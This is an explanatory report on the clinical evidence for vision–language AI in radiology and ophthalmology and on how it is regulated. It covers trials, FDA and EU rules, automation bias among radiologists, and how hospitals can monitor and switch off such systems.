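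In a similar study with five radiologists and 756 X-rays, the radiologists accepted more drafts without changes as time went on, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers suggest that the radiologists were growing more confident in the drafts. The radiologists may have learned when the drafts were reliable, or they may have checked them less carefully. A future study could distinguish these explanations by planting known errors in some drafts and comparing how many the radiologists catch at the beginning and at the end.

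In other studies, experts judge the system's reports directly. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a South Korean study in which seven thoracic radiologists found more than 85% of AI reports acceptable, a share similar to that for radiologists' reports. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), apparently about the same study, adds that the AI reports caught more abnormalities but raised more false alarms. Most of the radiologists surveyed did not consider the AI reports reliable enough to replace their own.

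Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* that, across the literature, doctors with a vision–language model were more accurate than doctors without one, while the evidence on models working alone was mixed. This supports using these models as assistants, but doctors in a study know they are being watched and may check the output more carefully than they would on a busy night.

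### Trials with current patients

Huang and colleagues also studied draft reports in live use, comparing 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with the model's help to 11,980 from before they started using it. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for easier cases.

Blinded reviewers found no difference in clinical accuracy between 400 reports that started as model drafts and 400 written without the model. This is reassuring about common errors, but a simple comparison of this size would miss a doubling of serious errors, from 2% to 4%, about 60% of the time.

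Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, randomly assigned six junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without drafts from the model Janus-Pro-CXR. One radiologist from each group reported on each of 297 patients, and a senior radiologist checked the reports before release. The average quality score was 4.37 out of 5 with the drafts and 4.11 without them, and reading time was 18.5% shorter with the drafts.

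The radiologists with drafts also diagnosed pneumonia in 55.2% of patients, compared with 36.4% for those without, a difference of about 56 diagnoses among the same 297 patients. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts made the radiologists more confident. None of the trial's main outcomes directly shows how many of the additional diagnoses were right, and each wrong one could lead to a needless course of antibiotics.

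With only three radiologists in each group, some of the differences between groups may come from the individual radiologists. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per radiologist and *ρ* measures how alike one radiologist's results are. With 99 patients per radiologist and a *ρ* of 0.05 (an assumed value), 297 readings give about as much information as 50 independent ones.

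The strongest trial so far is in eye care. In *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance* (August 2025), Wu, Qian and colleagues tested a vision–language model called EyeFM on 668 people at a Chinese screening centre. They randomly allocated the participants to 16 ophthalmologists, half of whom used EyeFM. Those who used it made the correct diagnosis in 92.2% of cases, compared with 75.4% for the others, and the correct referral decision in 92.2%, compared with 80.5%. Both differences are large, and the one in diagnosis would probably remain after correcting for the number of doctors.

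EyeFM may also have made patients more likely to follow a doctor's advice to see a specialist. In the EyeFM group, 33.7% of patients given this advice followed it, compared with 20.2% in the other group. About two thirds of those referred in the EyeFM group still didn't go, so a correct referral often led to no treatment. Ashraf, Adams and colleagues (2026) point out in *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* that the trial took place at a single centre and did not measure whether patients kept their sight.

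Such trials are rare for medical AI of any kind. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that, of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA, researchers could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Han, Acosta and colleagues found positive main results in 81% of the 86 published trials they reviewed in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, although researchers may be less likely to publish a trial that fails.

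### No trials of treatment advice

There seem to be no published silent runs, reader studies or randomised trials of a vision–language system that recommends treatment from a scan. The only evidence comes from small tests on archived cases. The EyeFM trial comes closest because it involved referrals, which are decisions about care, but the specialist chose the treatment.

Silent running could show how often such a system disagrees with doctors, but not which of them is right, because patients receive only the treatment that their doctor chose. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the model. One version uses only the patients whose treatment matched the model's advice and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual. If the model recommends drug B for a certain type of patient,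 and doctors gave B to 20% of them, each of those patients counts five times. The estimate is wrong if doctors based their choice on factors that affected the outcome but were not recorded. The method cannot produce an estimate for a treatment that doctors never gave.

A randomised trial avoids this problem but has to be large. Suppose a system changes the treatment of 10% of patients and spares one in five of those patients a bad outcome. If 10% of all patients would have a bad outcome without the system, using it lowers the rate to 8%. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if it randomised doctors instead of patients. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues add that a trial designed around its main outcome can miss rarer harms, so monitoring has to continue afterwards.

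### What the guidelines require

The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline lists what researchers who develop or evaluate language models should disclose so that others can judge their studies. The list includes details of the data, the model, the prompts, fairness and the intended setting, as well as access to the code. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the guideline to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that many did not report how they had prompted the model and few addressed fairness. Those omissions matter because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and its training data may include the test data, as *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out.

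DECIDE-AI is for the first small studies in live care. It covers how clinicians used the system, what changed during the study, and what errors or harms occurred. *Beyond Time Saved* describes it as suited to products that developers keep revising while doctors use them.

CONSORT-AI adds 11 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. Researchers have to state which version of the AI system they tested, how they handled poor-quality images, how its output contributed to decisions, and how they analysed errors.

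FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline from 2025, is broader and covers a system from design to monitoring after deployment. Its six principles are fairness, universality (working in different settings), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

The TRIPOD-LLM, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI guidelines don't require researchers to test a model on questions with the image removed, but they make it easier to notice when that test is missing.

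### Does full testing delay useful tools?

Testing delays a tool's use, so patients who would have benefited from it go without. Bai and colleagues cite figures of 1.9 radiologists per million people in low-income countries and 97.9 in high-income ones. Where nobody can interpret an X-ray, a flawed tool may be better than none, but nobody can correct its mistakes either.

Whether testing is worth the delay depends on how likely the tool is to be faulty. Suppose a good tool would help a hospital catch ten more effusions a month, while a faulty one would cause ten more misses a month for two years before anyone noticed. Compared with immediate use, three months of testing would mean 30 more missed effusions if the tool is good and 240 fewer if it is faulty. If the tests always detect a faulty tool, they do more good than harm when the chance of a fault is above 30/270, or 11%. If testing took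 a year, the threshold would be 33%.

Most of the eight tests need not take long. The first four use archived scans, and a hospital that takes 100 suitable X-rays a day could in 11 weeks scan the 7,700 patients needed for a silent run. Scanning the 154,000 patients needed to test a small group would take that hospital more than four years, so hospitals would have to pool their data or search their archives.

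Large randomised trials are slow and expensive, and not every tool needs one. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues think formal trials may be unnecessary for tools that only make clinicians more productive, but may be required for systems that determine diagnosis or treatment. A tool that drafts reports for a radiologist to check could therefore enter clinical use sooner than one that recommends a drug.

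Hospitals can also gather evidence while they introduce a system. A hospital group that can install the system at only a few sites at a time can choose the order at random and compare patients at sites that have it with patients at sites still waiting for it. The comparison does not delay installation any further.

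## Who checks these systems, and can they catch the errors?

Few hospitals can run every test themselves, so most rely partly on a regulator to check products before they go on sale. In the United States, this is the FDA's job, but only if the software counts as a medical device.

### When software is a medical device

US law exempts some software that helps doctors make decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), written by a law firm, explains that the software has to meet all four criteria in the statute:

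- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

A Med-VQA system fails the first criterion, so it is a device if its maker intends it for patient care.

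The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The 2022 version treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all four criteria, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains. Image analysis is still a device function.

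The exemption can leave one program in a chain unchecked. Suppose a cleared tool drafts a report from a chest X-ray, and a separate program uses only that text to suggest a treatment. The second program may be exempt because it never processes the image. If the encoder in the first tool has mistaken a consolidation for an effusion, the second program will suggest treatment for an effusion, and a doctor who reviews the basis for that suggestion will find that it follows from the report.

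### What clearance requires

Most radiology AI reaches the US market through a 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which usually involves testing the product's accuracy. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that patients do better when the product is used. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025.

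In October 2025, a petition on behalf of the company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to drop premarket review for some detection, diagnosis and triage tools if the manufacturer already had clearance for a similar one. Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), a policy blog, presents the proposal as a conditional model, not deregulation. The Radiological Society of North America objected that entirely new products, including ones with a novel architecture, could then enter clinical use without FDA review.

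The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, and its letter contains some evidence that the review is useful. For one type of detection or diagnosis software, every application that the FDA cleared over several years had been on hold at some point. The reasons always included problems with the performance tests or their results, although many of the manufacturers already had a cleared product. This suggests that experience with one product doesn't guarantee that a manufacturer will test the next one properly. A hold doesn't prove that the software was faulty, because the problem may have been in how the manufacturer tested it.

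The FDA suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans instead. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results the changed product must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the product, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company could retrain its encoder for a new scanner as long as sensitivity stayed above an agreed level. The protection depends on the tests in the plan. If they measure only overall accuracy, a retrained encoder could pass even if it confuses look-alike scans more often than before.

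Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the breakthrough designations of Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc First Read are not clearances. The designations involve none of these checks on the finished product.

MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions a possible exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation with the user, but a fixed protocol determines what UpDoc does.

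### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that rely on generative AI, including systems that write answers or reports about scans. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

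The paper rates the risk of a software function by its activity and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output. The activity scale runs from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under supervision, and acting alone. In FDA examples given by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, although neither function acts by itself. Among functions that do act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

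The FDA would judge the system by what it actually does, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive output less directive. By this standard, "there is an effusion on the left" is information, while "drain the effusion" is a directive. The difference may be small in practice if the hospital's protocol is to drain every effusion of a certain size.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require or explain how the two scales relate to the three existing classes of medical device.

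Before release, a manufacturer would test its product in two stages, an approach loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The first is benchmarking, which uses large sets of test questions to measure up to ten abilities. The second is clinical confirmation, for which the paper lists five methods:

- testing on past patients' data
- running the product silently alongside normal care
- using actors as patients
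- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- running a prospective study

The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study.

Several of the ten benchmark elements in Innolitics' list cover faults found in contrastive encoders and the systems built on them, including poor calibration, inconsistent answers to reworded questions, and uneven performance across patient groups. But the list includes no tests that remove or swap the image, or that use pairs of look-alike images. The element on patient groups mentions dialects, accents and literacy levels, which matter more for a chatbot than for software that interprets scans. A manufacturer could add the missing tests under a broad heading such as "clinical knowledge and task fidelity", but the list doesn't specify them.

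The FDA would evaluate the finished product as configured for use, not the foundation model alone. This is the right test for decisions about patients, but the language model's good guesses can hide a fault in the encoder. Setting the passing standard is also difficult. Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA should first have explained how manufacturers are to set acceptance criteria for a device whose output varies.

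### Less evidence before release, more after

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a system before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. After release, manufacturers could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a pre-release study measures one version on one group of patients, costs a company money before it has any revenue, and cannot predict every failure. Innolitics consults on FDA submissions, so it would gain from a cheaper route to market, but its point about one version and one group of patients is sound.

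The trade works less well for errors that nobody notices. If a system wrongly clears an X-ray and the radiologist agrees, no complaint or correction reaches the manufacturer. The FDA seems to have had similar doubts in April. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026) lists the limitations of monitoring after release among the agency's reasons for refusing Harrison.ai's petition. Lenz adds that FDA guidance already allows later data to fill some gaps, but that the agency has been reluctant to permit this in practice.

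### Files on third-party models

Many generative products contain a foundation model from another company, and Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that limited information about these models makes it hard to trace an error to its source. The FDA therefore asks whether model developers should be able to file information with it voluntarily. A file could describe the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures in healthcare and results for different groups, and how the developer will announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device manufacturer could refer to the file in its own application.

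Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product worked. The file would also be confidential, so the FDA might learn which encoder a product contains, but the hospital that bought the product would not. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", though manufacturers could create an incentive by refusing to buy models without a file.

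### After the comment period

Comments on the paper closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500, with conflicting advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales of risk but wants the FDA to exclude software that is not legally a device from the framework.

Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance, but that could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, individual decisions set precedents. The FDA authorised its first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly given it the power.

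Congress may also change the rules. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act. The bill would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and let the agency evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The draft was open for comment until 1 December.

### Is a model sold for fine-tuning already a device?

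A company might sell a hospital a vision–language model and leave the hospital to finish training it. Mosaic Clinical Technologies petitioned the FDA on 12 August 2026 to clarify whether such a model is already a medical device. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*, Mosaic argues that it is, provided the developer designed, trained and marketed it for diagnostic image analysis.

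Mosaic's main argument, based on intended use, is that a developer that advertises a model for diagnosis should not escape review just because the customer adjusts the model first. Mosaic also rejects the idea that doctors' freedom to practise medicine protects the companies that supply them. The software vendor RT Medical adds in a blog post that, according to the petition, several developers use their contracts to disclaim responsibility for the model's reliability or legal compliance. Radiologists then bear much of the responsibility for a model that no regulator has examined.

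The design of these systems partly supports the petition. A hospital that keeps the image encoder frozen during fine-tuning cannot restore details that the encoder loses, so it would inherit a fault that only the developer could fix.

There is also a good case against treating every such model as a device. Fine-tuning can change a model's accuracy greatly, so a test of the original might be a poor guide to the version doctors use. The FDA's discussion paper treats the finished product as the thing to evaluate. A broad rule could also discourage developers from releasing open models such as MedGemma. Researchers would lose a model they can inspect, and hospitals might turn to general chatbots that are harder to check.

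According to RT Medical, if these models are medical devices, many of those now distributed to hospitals are out of compliance, and if they are not, a company can avoid review by leaving the final training step to its customer.

Mosaic has a commercial interest in the first answer. AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation* identifies Cognita as Mosaic's AI business unit, and Cognita's chest X-ray product is heading for FDA review. Competitors that sell unreviewed models for fine-tuning avoid the cost of that review. Mosaic's parent company, Radiology Partners, also runs the largest radiology practice in the United States, so it may want developers to carry more of the liability. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they give the FDA reason to look for a narrower rule than the one that suits Mosaic best. For instance, the FDA could review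 the developer's diagnostic claims and make the hospital responsible for testing its fine-tuned version.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

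The FDA has to answer Mosaic's petition, but no answer seems to have appeared yet.

### The European Union

One of the two EU laws that regulate these systems, the Medical Device Regulation, applies to software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer before the software can go on sale.

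The AI Act classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device, which includes nearly all software that interprets scans for patient care. The Act adds duties on training data, record keeping, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The manufacturer can show in a single assessment that it meets both the Act and medical device law.

The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices were due to apply from August 2027, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies in full. Systems on the market before the new date will come under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and replacing the encoder might count as such a change. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part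 of the AI Act where most of these duties would not apply directly. If that becomes law, the postponed duties may never apply in their present form to medical devices.

European law is clearer than US law about hospitals that make their own devices. A hospital can make a device without review by a notified body if it meets the basic safety requirements, doesn't transfer the device to another organisation, and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. This exemption might cover a hospital that fine-tunes an open model for its own patients, but not a company that sells the model to many hospitals.

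The AI Act also requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This matters because regulators on both sides of the Atlantic consider a system safer when a clinician supervises it.

### Do radiologists catch wrong output?

Harrison.ai claimed in its petition that radiologists readily detect changes that make such software less safe, because they examine the images themselves. The FDA rejected this. A radiologist often doesn't know the patient's true condition at the time, so a wrong output may lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone can recognise the error. For example, only a biopsy may show whether the software was right about a suspicious mammogram.

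Experiments support the FDA's view. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

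| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions helped too, which accounts for part of the gap in the table, so the harm from wrong suggestions was smaller than the full gap.

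*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists' readings with and without AI results. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The results that supposedly came from AI were wrong for 12 X-rays, with eight false alarms and four missed cases. On the missed cases, the radiologists' miss rate was 2.7% without AI and 33.0% when the AI result wrongly showed nothing suspicious. On the false alarms, their false-positive rate was 51.4% without AI and 86.0% with the incorrect AI result.

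We can use these figures to estimate how good a system must be before it helps. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 2.7% of cancers. With the system, the radiologist catches every cancer it finds but misses 33.0% of those it misses. If the system misses a share *e* of all cancers, the radiologist using it misses a share 0.33*e*, which is lower than 2.7% only if *e* is below about 8%. The real threshold could be very different, because the 33.0% comes from only four X-rays, and radiologists working alone rarely missed the cancers on them. But the calculation shows how a supervised system can do harm even if the radiologist corrects two thirds of its misses.

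Small changes in how the radiologists worked affected their error rates. Their miss rate on the four cases the software missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7% when the software outlined the suspicious region in the cases it did flag. Their false-positive rate was 86.0% when they were told that the AI results would be kept on file and 80.5% when told that the results would be deleted, which suggests that some of them were reluctant to disagree with the software on the record.

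Neither experiment involved a vision–language model, and a fluent written answer might be more or less persuasive than a score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) did test written advice from a language model, although its cases were written descriptions. In this randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, the group whose advice contained deliberate errors in some cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice did not contain these errors. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, so training alone did not prevent the problem.

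Human review is most useful when the doctor's errors are independent of the system's. A hospital can protect that independence by having the radiologist record a first impression before seeing the system's answer. This would use up much of the time that draft reports save, so a hospital might reserve it for decisions with serious consequences or for a random sample of cases.

### What a hospital can do

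The American College of Radiology (ACR) argues that individual sites need programmes to manage the quality of AI before, during and after deployment, and expects to accredit them, as it already accredits imaging equipment. The work begins with testing the software on the hospital's own patients. After that, the hospital has to detect changes in the software and changes in its patients and scanners, since either can happen without the other.

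To control software changes, a contract can require the supplier to keep a fixed version in place and give notice before replacing any part of it. The hospital can also run a stored set of reference scans through the system every night, a check that Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024 for models that run on another company's servers. This check can be very sensitive if the supplier provides embeddings, because an unchanged encoder gives the same scan the same embedding apart from tiny rounding differences. If the supplier provides only answers, a change may go unnoticed until it alters the answer for one of the reference scans.

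An encoder update can also break a search of old cases. Suppose the old encoder stored a scan as (3, 4), and the new one rotates every embedding by a quarter turn, so the same scan becomes (−4, 3). The rotation preserves the similarities between scans embedded by the same encoder, but the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings of this scan is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0, so the search would treat the scan as unrelated to its own stored copy. The hospital therefore has to embed the whole archive again whenever the encoder changes.

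Drift monitoring is meant to detect changes in patients and scanners, which the nightly check cannot detect because its scans never change. The easiest method is to track how often the system flags a finding, but this can miss a serious decline. Suppose a hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day, 5% of patients have an effusion, and the system wrongly flags 10% of the others. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% after a scanner upgrade, the average number of flags drops from 98 a week to 91. Chance alone moves the weekly count by up to 18 in either direction, so the decline would be hard to see.

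The hospital would need about 9,300 X-rays, or 13 weeks, for an 80% chance of detecting this drop, and the system would miss about 90 additional effusions in that time. If the hospital instead reread a random sample of the X-rays that the system has cleared, it would need only roughly 500 for a similar chance, because the share of these patients who have an effusion rises from 0.6% to 1.7%.

The American College of Radiology's monitoring registry, Assess-AI, lets hospitals pool data on how their AI tools perform. Comparing a tool's output with the radiologist's final report is a practical way to collect such data, but it undercounts errors if radiologists defer to the tool. If a system misses 30 effusions and the radiologist accepts 10 of those misses, the comparison finds only 20. Whoever rereads the X-rays to check for errors should therefore not see the system's answer or the original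 report.

Incident reporting has a similar limit. If a device may have contributed to a death, US hospitals must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer. If it may have contributed to a serious injury, they must report it at least to the manufacturer. They don't have to report an error that a doctor caught in time. Such near misses are more common than injuries and can reveal a pattern before anyone is hurt, so hospitals have good reason to record them and send them to the supplier anyway. Each record should include the details investigators would need to trace the error to the encoder.

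Someone also needs the authority to switch the system off without waiting for a committee or the supplier. The hospital can name that person in advance and decide what would trigger a shutdown, such as an unannounced software change or a miss rate above the limit set before testing. The hospital needs enough radiologists to work without the system. If it has cut staff because reporting became faster, it may be unable to switch the system off.
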